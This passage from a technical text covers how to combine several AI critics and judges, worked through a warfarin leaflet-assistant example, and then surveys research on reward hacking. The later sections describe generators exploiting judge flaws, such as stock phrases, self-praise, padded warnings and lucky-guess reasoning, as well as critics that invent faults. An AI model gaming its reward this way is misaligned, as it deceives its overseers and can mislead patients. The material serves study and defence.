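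The same formula can lead the leaflet developers to the opposite choice. If a missed warning does as much harm as 500 lost minutes, and the other costs stay the same, an alarm is worth raising at any probability above 3%, so one that is right 30% of the time is easily worth a pharmacist's attention. The greater risk for the developers, which Trębacz and colleagues also describe, is that people will treat a pass as a guarantee. In the worked example, one in 87 replies that pass is still wrong.

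## Combining the verdicts of several critics

The leaflet assistant has separate critics for factual support, missing warnings and clarity. When the generator produces several replies, the critics will often rate different ones best, so the system needs a rule for combining their verdicts into one decision. Different rules can lead to different choices from the same verdicts.

### Five rules and five answers

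Suppose the generator writes five replies to the patient on warfarin, and each critic scores every reply from 0 to 1. The scores below are invented. In the weighted average, factual support and warnings each have a weight of 0.45, and clarity has a weight of 0.10.

| Reply | Factual support | Warnings | Clarity | Critics ranking it first | Average | Weighted average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
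| A | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| D | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| E | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

- A majority vote picks A, because two of the three critics rank it first.
- The plain average picks B.
- Learned weights pick D. Developers would get such weights by fitting them to replies that people have labelled.
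- The lowest-score rule picks C, the reply whose worst score is highest.
- A veto picks E, if the warnings critic can reject any reply it scores below 0.9.

Majority voting does badly here because it is meant for critics that all answer the same question. These critics answer different questions, so the two that can't detect a missing warning outvote the one that can. Averaging lets reply B's clear wording partly make up for its vague warning, as a weighted sum does in token-level steering. The lowest-score rule avoids this, but the critic that scores most harshly then determines the result.

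A veto suits a requirement that nothing else can make up for, but it can leave the system with no reply to send. If the factual-support critic could also veto replies that score below 0.9, it would pass only A and B, and the warnings critic would reject both. The question would then go to a pharmacist, which is sensible for a medicine leaflet.

Each extra critic with a veto blocks more good replies. Suppose three critics each wrongly reject 5% of good replies and make their mistakes independently. If any one of them can veto, the system blocks 14% of good replies, whereas a majority vote blocks less than 1%. The benefit of vetoes over a majority vote depends on what the critics check. If all three look for the same fault and each catches it 80% of the time, vetoes catch 99% of cases and a majority vote catches 90%. If only one critic can detect the fault, vetoes still catch at least 80%,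 but a majority vote catches about 8%, because another critic must also reject the reply by mistake.

### Why reward models' scores can't simply be averaged

The leaflet critics all score from 0 to 1, but reward models have no common scale. Suppose one model gives reply B a 6 and reply D a 4 on a scale from −10 to 10, while another gives them 0.2 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The plain averages are 3.1 for B and 2.45 for D, so B wins, even though the first model scores B only slightly higher for its range and the second scores D much higher. If the first model's scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the averages become 0.5 and 0.8, and D wins.

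Reward models can have different zero points without causing problems when the system compares replies to one prompt. Problems arise when the gaps between their scores differ in size. In principle, two reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry formula express these gaps in the same unit, but a model trained on clear-cut comparisons may learn much larger gaps than one trained on close calls. Other reward models learn from ratings instead of comparisons, so their gaps have a different meaning.

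Rescaling scores to the same range helps but doesn't solve the problem, because 0.8 could still be a poor score from one critic and a good one from another.

Written critiques can't be averaged like scores, so another model has to merge them. In *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had four models each list the faults in an answer. GPT-4 then sorted these fault descriptions into seven quality categories and wrote a single critique from the ones it judged accurate. The researchers kept the models from discussing their critiques because early tests showed that models easily swayed one another. But GPT-4 was also one of the four critics, so the merged critique may keep GPT-4's own mistakes.

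### Multi-Agent Verification

A system can avoid the problem of scale by asking each critic only to approve or reject. In *Multi-Agent Verification*, Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025) used ordinary language models as critics, each prompted to check one aspect of an answer. Their system samples several answers and returns the one with the most approvals.

The 20 critics differed in three ways: the underlying model (GPT-4o mini or Gemini 1.5 Flash), what they checked (such as logic, facts or unit conversions), and how they checked it (such as going step by step or looking for common mistakes). For each set of tasks, the researchers kept the subset of critics that worked best on up to 100 validation questions.

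One of the paper's examples shows why counting approvals can mislead. Five critics examine a wrong solution to a maths problem, and two approve it. One gives its verdict without any reasoning. The other looks for mistakes in unit conversions and approves the solution because the problem has no units to convert.

The main tests used 16 candidate answers. The comparison methods were using an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which was the best of its size on RewardBench at the time, and taking the most common of the 16 answers.

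| Generator and task | Multi-Agent Verification | Reward model | Majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, MATH | 66.0% | 61.7% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4o, MATH | 76.3% | 80.7% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o mini, MATH | 73.0% | 72.3% | 74.7% |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 36.7% | 31.0% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPQA Diamond (hard science) | 42.0% | 46.0% | 40.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, HumanEval (programming) | 32.0% | 51.0% | 25.0% |

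Across eight generators and four sets of tasks, the method beat the reward model in 21 of 32 comparisons, tied in five and lost six. It beat the majority answer in 25, tied in one and lost six. Each result comes from 100 or 300 questions, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Five of the six losses to the majority answer came when the generator was GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini. The critics ran on models no stronger than these generators, which may be why the critics helped so little.

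Using different critics helped only slightly. Lifshitz and colleagues compared the varied panel with repeated queries to the best single critic. The panel scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, but its average lead was 1.3 points. Choosing a subset of critics instead of using all 20 added about 1.4 points. The selection looks noisy, since the six critics chosen for MATH include one that checks unit conversions but neither of the two that check mathematical correctness.

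The method also needs many calls to the critics. With 16 candidates and six critics, it makes 96 calls. At small budgets this leaves too little computation for generating answers, so the method does worse than the simpler ones, but it does better than they do at large budgets. With 256 candidates from Gemini 1.5 Flash, it reached 69% on MATH, while the other two methods had levelled off at about 61%.

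### Weaver

Counting approvals gives a poor critic as much influence as a good one. Developers could weight each critic by its accuracy, but measuring accuracy normally takes many labelled answers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) proposes Weaver, which estimates accuracy mostly from how often the critics agree with one another.

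A simplified version with three critics shows how this is possible. Assume that half of the answers are correct and that each critic is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers. For each pair of critics, define

agreement score = share of answers on which they agree − share on which they disagree

If a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies of the first two critics and they make their mistakes independently, their agreement score equals (2a₁ − 1) × (2a₂ − 1). Three critics give three such equations with three unknowns, and solving them for the first critic gives

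(2a₁ − 1)² = score₁₂ × score₁₃ / score₂₃

Suppose critics 1 and 2 agree on 74% of answers, critics 1 and 3 on 66%, and critics 2 and 3 on 62%. The agreement scores are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The formula gives 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so 2a₁ − 1 is 0.8 and critic 1 is 90% accurate. The same method gives 80% for critic 2 and 70% for critic 3, all without any labelled answers.

The accuracies then determine how much each verdict counts. If the first critic approves an answer and the other two reject it, the odds that the answer is correct are 9 × (1/4) × (3/7), or about 0.96 to 1, which is a probability of 49%. The first critic's approval almost balances the two rejections, whereas a majority vote would reject the answer.

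Weaver uses a more general version of these equations, in which a critic can have different accuracies on correct and incorrect answers. It searches for the values that best fit the agreement between every pair of critics at once.

The calculation assumes that the critics' verdicts are conditionally independent, meaning that once it is known whether an answer is correct, one critic's verdict gives no further information about another's. If two critics tend to miss the same errors, the method treats their agreement as evidence that both are accurate. In an extreme case, critic 1 is 90% accurate, while critics 2 and 3 are 70% accurate and always give identical verdicts. The formula then estimates the accuracy of critics 2 and 3 at 100% and that of critic 1 at only 66%.

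The sign of 2a₁ − 1 is also ambiguous, because (2a₁ − 1)² has both a positive and a negative square root. Three critics that are usually wrong would agree just as often as three that are usually right. Weaver therefore requires most of its critics to be better than chance, and it removes those that approve or reject almost everything. In one test, this filtering raised average accuracy from 79.4% to 85.2%.

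Saad-Falcon and colleagues used 33 critics, some of them reward models and others prompted judges, to choose among 100 answers from Llama 3.3 70B. The averages below cover competition maths, hard science questions and two sets of general-knowledge questions.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer, with no choice | 68.4% |
| Unweighted average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
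| Multi-Agent Verification | 71.6% |
| Majority answer | 72.2% |
| Top reward model on RewardBench | 72.7% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Pass@100 | 91.9% |

The generation-verification gap is the paper's term for the difference between pass@n and the accuracy of the chosen answers. The gap was 19.7 points with majority voting and 4.2 with Weaver.

Weaver still needs some labels, though far fewer than ordinary training of the weights requires. It uses them to estimate what share of answers are correct and to choose the threshold that turns each reward model's score into an approval or a rejection. Weaver averaged 79.0% with a fixed threshold of 0.5, 84.5% with labels for 1% of the data, and 87.5% with labels for 5%. The researchers also used labels to exclude reward models that ranked answers no better than chance on the benchmarks' training questions. With labels for the whole data set, weights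 trained the ordinary way beat a plain average by up to 11.2 points, but with labels for only 1%, their accuracy dropped by an average of 20.1%.

Running 33 critics on 100 answers takes a lot of computation. To reduce it, the researchers trained a single critic with 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's combined score from the question and answer. This critic kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation for checking by up to 99.97%. It was trained on 80% of a benchmark's questions and tested on the other 20%, so a new kind of task would probably need a newly trained critic. It also returns only one number, so developers can't see which of the original critics would have given an answer a low score.

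### How many votes a panel is worth

An additional critic adds less information if it makes the same mistakes as the others. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this effect with nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judge read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. This is similar to the task of the leaflet's factual-support critic. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and their most common label counted as correct.

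To find the number of effective votes, record each judge's result on an item as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct label. If n judges' errors all have variance v and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

(v / n) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With m independent judges, it would be v / m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that would be as informative as the panel:

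effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The mean correlation between the nine judges' errors was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because five already provide 1.96 effective votes and the total can't exceed 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, however many are added.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, while the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. In a simulation where judges with the same error rates voted independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would almost never all agree on a wrong label.

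Some of these errors arose because the items were difficult. People disagreed on many items in the sample, and for 22 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, no label had majority support among the annotators. But on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes.

Common ways of making a panel more varied or careful did little. The mean error correlation was 0.44 for judges from the same family and only slightly lower, 0.39, for judges from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the mean correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Weighting votes by the judges' accuracy gave a panel accuracy of 72.2%. Dawid–Skene, an older method that, like Weaver, estimates accuracy from agreement and assumes conditional independence,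 gave 70.7%, worse than an ordinary vote.

On three other sets of questions, the best judge clearly beat the panel, for example by 95.5% to 92.7% on RewardBench. But a developer needs labelled data to find out which judge is best. The average judge in the main test was right only 67.5% of the time, so the panel was a safer choice than a judge picked at random.

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the same number of effective votes but a better result for the panel. It used seven model families, with three prompts each, to check 12,726 product descriptions from an online shop. Each of the 21 judges decided whether the text supported a stated property, such as a colour or material. The mean correlation between their errors was 0.36, so together they were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the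 best single judge.

The reference labels are biased towards the panel. For 88.9% of the products, Scarinci and colleagues accepted the original label without human review because the panel agreed with it. An expert checked 400 of these labels and overturned 3%, all on products where the judges were split. After weighting for how often the judges were unanimous, the team estimates that about 2% of all the released labels are wrong. The panel's wrong answers are counted as correct in those cases, so its real lead over the best judge could be much smaller than three points.

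This study found a clearer benefit from combining judges from different model families. The mean error correlation was 0.53 for judges that shared a model and 0.34 for judges that didn't. Three judges from different families averaged 91.8%, while one model with three prompts averaged 89.9%.

### Why panels help in some studies and not in others

Weaver gained more than 15 points over majority voting, Multi-Agent Verification usually gained a few, and Kohli's panel gained almost nothing. These results are easier to reconcile if we consider separately what each method was compared with, which tasks it was tested on and which critics it used.

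Kohli compared the panel with its best single member, chosen using the correct answers. The headline results for Multi-Agent Verification and Weaver use weaker comparisons, such as a majority answer or a reward model chosen for its rank on a general benchmark. Multi-Agent Verification beat its own best critic, asked repeatedly, by only 1.3 points. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also report the best single reward model's scores on three of their benchmarks. It scored 94.4% on competition maths, slightly above Weaver's 93.4%, which fits Kohli's finding. But Weaver won by 72.1% to 58.4% on hard science questions and by 90.2% to 81.8% on MMLU-Pro, so Kohli's stricter comparison does not fully explain why the results differ.

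The tasks also differ. Kohli's judges had to label each item correctly, whereas the other two methods only had to rank a correct answer above the incorrect ones. A critic that scores every answer to a question too highly makes many labelling errors but may still rank the answers correctly. If all the critics on a panel had this bias, it would lower the panel's score in Kohli's test but do little harm in a best-of-n system. If they all favoured the same wrong answer, the results would be worse in both.

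Discounting weak critics also helped more where the critics differed more in accuracy. Kohli's nine critics were all general chat models with the same prompt, and their accuracies ranged only from 64% to 72%, so weighting them by accuracy barely changed the result. Weaver's critics were of several types and differed in accuracy by about 29 points, so removing or discounting the bad ones made a large difference. The unweighted average of ten reward models scored only 69.1%, which suggests that much of Weaver's gain came from limiting the influence of poor critics. Multi-Agent Verification also depends on the choice of critics. It scored slightly below majority voting when Saad-Falcon and colleagues based every critic on the same Llama model as the generator.

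Before building a panel of critics, developers should find their best single critic so they can compare the panel against it. If they can't get enough labelled data to identify that critic, a panel offers some protection against choosing a bad one.

### Measuring correlation before adding a critic

Developers can estimate what a new critic would add before they put it into the system. In Kohli's data, the number of effective votes settled once the sample reached about 200 to 300 labelled items. The existing critics and the new one all judge the same items, and the developers record where each is wrong. For two critics with error rates e₁ and e₂, the correlation is

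(share of items both get wrong − e₁ × e₂) / √(e₁ × (1 − e₁) × e₂ × (1 − e₂))

If two critics are each wrong on 20% of items and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 4%. If both are wrong on 12%, the correlation between their errors is (0.12 − 0.04) / 0.16, or 0.5.

Suppose three existing critics have a mean correlation of 0.4, which makes them worth 1.67 votes. Adding a fourth critic with a correlation of 0.4 with each of them raises this only to 1.82. If its correlation with each is 0.1 instead, the mean across all six pairs falls to 0.25 and the total rises to 2.29 votes.

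A higher number of effective votes doesn't guarantee better verdicts. A critic that guesses at random would raise the number, because its errors are unrelated to those of the other critics. Developers therefore also have to compare the panel's accuracy with and without the new critic. In Kohli's panel, removing Gemini 2.5 Pro slightly reduced the number of effective votes but raised accuracy by 1.3 points. Removing Llama 4 Scout reduced the number more than removing any other judge did, but lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

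When errors are rare, the developers should add replies with known errors to the sample, as they would when testing a single judge. They should also calculate the correlations separately for wrong and right replies, because two critics may miss the same errors without raising the same false alarms.

For critics with a veto, counting the wrong replies that only a new critic catches is more useful than calculating a correlation. Suppose the existing critics catch 80 of 100 wrong replies. A new critic that catches 70 adds only four if the others already catch 66 of those. One that catches 25 adds 12 if the others already catch 13 of those. The developers can then weigh the extra catches against the number of good replies that only the new critic would block.

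## Preventing the generator from exploiting its critics

Developers usually measure a critic's error rates on ordinary replies. Once a system uses the critic's scores to select replies or train the generator, the replies change and the measured rates may no longer hold.

Suppose the leaflet assistant's clarity judge gives its top score to any reply containing the phrase "in plain English", however confusing the rest is. If one reply in 1,000 contains the phrase, developers who test the judge on 1,000 ordinary replies will probably see it once or not at all. But if the system writes 16 replies to each question and sends the one with the highest score, 1.6% of patients get a reply with the phrase. With 1,000 candidates, 63% do. Training on the judge's scores can raise the share further, because each rewarded reply with the phrase makes the phrase more likely in the next round.

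### How hard best-of-n pushes

Best-of-n can multiply the probability of any particular reply by at most n, which is why 16 candidates could raise the phrase's share from 0.1% to no more than 1.6%. The overall pressure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the replies the system sends and the replies the generator writes unaided:

divergence ≤ log n − (n − 1) / n

This formula follows from ranking all possible replies by the critic's score, from u = 0 for the lowest to u = 1 for the highest. An ordinary reply is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. The best of n replies has density n × u^(n − 1) at u, because any of the n replies can land there while the other n − 1 fall below it. The divergence is the average of the logarithm of this density over the chosen replies, which is log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u). The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n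 − 1)/n. This result is exact if no two replies tie and an upper bound if some do.

For n = 16, log n is 2.773 and 15/16 is 0.938, so the pressure is about 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It grows slowly with n, reaching about 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and 10 at n = 60,000.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of this pressure's effects. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a generator's answers against each small model and scored the results with the large one.

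The large model's score, which counts as true quality here, first rose and then fell while the small models' scores kept climbing. For best-of-n, the curve was

true quality = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the divergence, α reflects how useful the critic is at first and β how fast its errors catch up. Quality peaks at d = α / 2β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, it is 0.90 at n = 16, peaks at 1.00 near n = 150 and is back down to 0.66 at n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

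Random error alone would not produce the fall. If the critic's score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, the real part of any gain in score would be

variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of noise)

If the variances were equal, half of every gain in score would be real, so quality would keep rising, but half as fast as the score. Quality falls only if the critic's errors get worse among the replies it scores highest, as they do with the phrase "in plain English".

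Larger critics and more training data both helped. Penalising the generator for drifting from its original version, a common safeguard in reinforcement learning, did not help, because it had about the same effect on true quality as stopping training earlier.

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for how much data a given amount of optimisation needs. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people, critics with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly in proportion to

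√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the critic and K is the divergence. The rule fitted the results closely, with an R² between 97% and 99%.

Once the divergence K passes roughly log M, where M is the number of comparisons, further optimisation adds risk without improving quality. Best-of-n has a divergence of about log n − 1, so doubling the comparisons justifies roughly doubling n. But returns on data are poor, because doubling the achievable gain requires quadrupling log M, for example by going from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion. In the theory behind this rule, only comparisons relevant to the prompt count, so a large general data set may support very little optimisation of replies about one medicine.

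### Satisfying the rubric with worse replies

A rubric looks harder to exploit than a single score because it lists what a good reply contains. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter generator on medical and scientific questions. During training, one critic, either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, decided which criteria each reply met. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same replies against the same rubrics but did not influence training.

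Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share of the training critic's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the critic on medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65%, while with GPT-OSS-120B it stayed between 15% and 21%. The weaker critic's mistakes also harmed the generator on HealthBench, a separate medical test. The generator's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The generator trained with the stronger critic was still improving at the end.

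Both critics made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. They gave replies credit for meeting only part of a criterion, for implying something without stating it, or for merely being on topic.

A better critic did not fix flaws in the rubric. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the three-model panel preferred the trained generator's replies on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric. Without the rubric, the panel preferred the untrained generator's replies on 78.4%. After training, completeness rose by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

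The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a reply for containing something, while less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts a reply should include is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues found that replies grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones, but they did not vary a rubric's balance of rewards and penalties to confirm the cause.

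The leaflet assistant's missing-warnings critic has this weakness. A generator trained to satisfy it could copy every warning in the leaflet into every reply, and the patient on warfarin might miss the one that matters. The rubric needs at least one criterion that such a reply would fail, such as including only warnings that apply to the patient.

### Planting a bias to study it

In real training, nobody knows the true quality of each reply or which of a judge's biases the generator has found. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get round this by planting a known bias. They model a judge's score as

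score = true quality + bias + noise

and define reward hacking as training in which the average bias goes up while true quality stays level or falls. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores each reply against the rubric, and a second judge adds a bonus of 0.5 if the reply has a chosen feature, such as praise for itself. The generator is trained on the total, but the researchers record the two parts separately, so they can see when the scores diverge.

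One study planted four biases, one at a time, in an instruction-following task and a medical task, with Qwen3-4B as the generator. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. It can leave a model worse than it was before training. On HealthBench, the untrained generator scored 42.8. Training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

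Hacking began after 68 to 478 training steps, depending largely on whether the rewarded feature already tended to occur in good replies. Self-praise was rarer in successful replies than in failed ones, and hacking through it began only after more than 450 steps. With features that were about equally common in both, hacking began after 68 to 116 steps, probably because ordinary training was already reinforcing the replies that contained them.

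The damage did not always show up on a second benchmark. After training on instructions with the self-praise bonus, the generator's score on a strict instruction-following test fell from 31.7 to 23.7. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares replies, it scored 10.5, slightly higher than the untrained generator (10.3) and clearly higher than the one trained without the bonus (8.5). The judging model may favour some of the same features that the generator had learned to produce.

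Wang and colleagues also built an agent that detects hacking from training logs. It sees the prompts, replies, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It works as follows:

1. It compares early replies with late ones and proposes a shortcut that might explain the difference.
2. It writes code to count how often the shortcut occurs at different steps.
3. It narrows down the point at which the shortcut starts to spread.
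4. It reads high-scoring replies from around that point, and raises an alarm only if they support the explanation.

The agent found all six cases. Its best version placed the start of hacking inside or very near the reference interval in every run, with a total error of 11 steps across the six. Monitors that read one reply's reasoning at a time missed three cases, because a little self-praise in a single reply looks harmless. The comparison included only runs with hacking and only one planted bias per run, so it doesn't measure the false-alarm rate and may overstate how well the agent would do in real training, which is messier.

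### Predicting which flaw training will exploit

Developers would rather know a critic's dangerous flaws before training than find them in the logs. Testing the critic alone isn't enough, because a generator can't exploit a flaw that its replies never trigger. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore multiply two rates:

exposure = replies per training step × share of replies with the pattern × share of those the judge accepts

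Here, a "pattern" is a type of worthless answer that some judges mark as correct. The rates in the table are invented, but the 256 replies per step match the experiments.

| Pattern | Share of the generator's replies | Judge accepts | Rewarded replies per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0% | 60% | 6.1 |
| B | 1.2% | 90% | 2.8 |
| C | 5.0% | 10% | 1.3 |

Testing only the judge would point to B, and watching only the generator would point to C. Exposure points to A.

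The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter generator on maths problems in 36 runs, with seven judges as the only source of reward. The generator exploited its judge in 12 runs, and in all 12 the pattern with the highest exposure spread first. The pattern the judge accepted most often spread first in only six, and the one the generator produced most often in only two. The first pattern to spread typically began to do so quickly after earning a few hundred rewards.

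Exploitation happened only on hard problems. Like Caddie's, the training method compares eight attempts at the same problem, so a reward counts for more when the other attempts earn nothing. A worthless answer that was accepted influenced training about 2.6 times as much on hard problems as on easy ones.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether it would be exploited. Of two related judges, the more accurate one (97.9% against 93.3%) was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, and the other in only one of three. When the researchers added a rule to block the winning pattern in two runs, another pattern replaced it after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps.

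An important limitation of the experiment is that Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns in the generator's earlier training, because only 19 of the original generator's 174,760 answers fell into any of them, far too few for exploitation to start. In the main runs, planted answers made up about a quarter of the earlier training data. In six further runs, they planted only two patterns, at 3% to 3.8% of the data, and exposure still correctly identified the winning pattern every time. Larger generators may discover patterns that nobody thought to test for.

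Before training the leaflet assistant, the developers could sample a few thousand of its replies and look for patterns that the critics might wrongly reward, such as answering every question with "ask your doctor". They would then write worthless replies that follow each pattern and measure how often the critics accept them. They would multiply each pattern's acceptance rate by its frequency in the sample and start with the pattern that scores highest.

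### Using several critics, with recalibrated weights

If only one critic overrates "in plain English", the others can outvote it. Eisenstein and colleagues put the evidence for this remedy in the title of a paper from 2023: ensembles of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". The limit comes from shared errors. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, calculate it for a simple case in which all critics are equally good and their scores are normally distributed:

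accuracy = Φ(√(effective votes) / σ)

Here σ is the size of each critic's errors relative to the gap between right and wrong answers, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the effective votes follow the formula for correlated judges in the section on combining verdicts. If σ is 1, one critic is right 84% of the time. With an error correlation of 0.4, nine critics reach 93%, and adding more cannot raise accuracy above 94%. These figures apply to ordinary answers, and heavy optimisation pushes the generator towards the remaining 6%, which the critics misjudge.

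SLOP, the method in that paper, also adjusts how much each critic counts. The system generates many candidate answers and scores each with a weighted sum of the critics' scores. It tunes the weights on a small set of questions with known answers, repeatedly adjusting the weights to make the selected answers more accurate. A weight can be negative, which is useful when a critic is wrong more often than chance.

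The main test used 200 school maths questions to set the weights and 1,119 others to measure the result. Four small language models served as critics, each scoring an answer by the probability it assigned to the text. The figures are averages over 20 to 200 candidates.

| Generator | Single answer | Equal weights | Best ordinary best-of-n | Recalibrated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 55.5% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
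| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 56.0% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 71.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.3% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

Recalibration clearly beat equal weights for the three weaker generators and made no difference for the strongest. It beat the best ordinary method by only one to three points, although a developer wouldn't know in advance which ordinary method was best. The weights differed greatly between generators, so each new generator needs its own calibration. This takes minutes and requires no training run, but the labelled questions have to resemble the ones the system will receive.

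### Attacking the rubric before training does

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, RubricArmor, that looks for gaps in a rubric by trying to exploit them. One model writes a bad reply that meets every criterion. In the paper's example, a rubric for naming the capital of France gives full marks to a reply that names Paris but places it in Asia. A separate judge confirms that the fault is serious. Another model then revises the rubric until the reply loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the revision hasn't damaged the other criteria. The process repeats for up to seven rounds, stopping early if three in a row bring no change.

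On nine sets of paired replies, the repaired rubrics picked the better reply 77.09% of the time, compared with 73.97% for the best existing method and 70.11% for rubrics written in one go. Accuracy fell to 71.69% when the attacking model only described possible faults instead of writing out the bad reply. The repaired rubrics were hardly any longer than the originals, so the improvement came from better criteria.

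Yang and colleagues then trained three generators with the rubrics, and RubricArmor came first on 13 of 15 measures. It also led on every measure that corrects for length or style, which suggests that its generators weren't simply writing longer replies. The researchers call this indirect evidence because they did not measure hacking during training.

The same attack would be useful for the leaflet assistant. A reply that buries the warfarin warning among fifteen irrelevant ones should pass the original list of warnings and fail the repaired one. The pharmacist should approve each change to the rubric, because otherwise an error by the confirming judge would become part of it.

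### Requiring sound steps as well as the right answer

A lucky guess can get past a program that compares final answers. *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is asked for the area of a circle of radius 2 and uses the formula for the circumference. Both come to 4π, so the answer is right despite the wrong reasoning. Human experts found this kind of luck in 16.98% of the responses they checked in a collection of science and engineering problems.

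The remedy is to reward the generator only if its answer is correct and a critic judges its reasoning sound. With GPT-OSS-120B as the critic, a 14-billion-parameter generator trained this way averaged 47.07% over seven benchmarks, compared with 43.15% when only the answer was rewarded. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 28.85% to 37.14%. The stricter reward can also do harm, as the generator's score on one science benchmark fell from 41.26% to 31.60%. An 8-billion-parameter generator scored higher with the stricter reward on all seven benchmarks.

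The critic recognised only 46% of the lucky guesses in PRIME's deliberately difficult test set, and four models built specifically to check answers recognised between 5% and 12%. Across the five critics tried in training, those with higher accuracy on PRIME produced better generators, so such a test is a sensible way to choose a critic. However, the benchmarks used to compare the generators score only final answers, so they can't show whether the generator's reasoning became sounder or only more convincing to the critic.

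*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) relies much less on the step critic. When some attempts at a problem are right and others wrong, it trains on the answers alone. It uses the step critic only when every attempt fails, because answer-based training then has nothing to learn from. A 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 45.6% of one set of maths problems. VeriGate then compares the critic's scores within the group of attempts, so a trick that raises all the scores equally brings no advantage. Agrawal and colleagues report an average improvement of about 20% for that model and 12% for one with 7 billion parameters, with less hacking than when the step critic's total score was the reward. This makes VeriGate better suited than PRIME to a critic that developers don't fully trust, although PRIME is better suited to catching lucky guesses.

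### Checking the critic's complaints

Training can teach a critic to exploit its own reward. A critic rewarded for giving bad proofs low marks can give the right mark but justify it with faults that don't exist. *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a 2025 system for writing and checking proofs, adds a second check on whether the faults the critic names are real. The paper reports that this greatly reduced invented faults.

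The better critic then trains the proof writer, and the improved writer produces proofs that are harder to check, which are used to train the critic further. The system does much of this labelling without people by spending more computation on checking the hard cases. The arrangement protects against false complaints, but the second check can miss the same errors as the first critic, and the proof writer is then rewarded for flawed proofs.

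### Penalising what the model writes down

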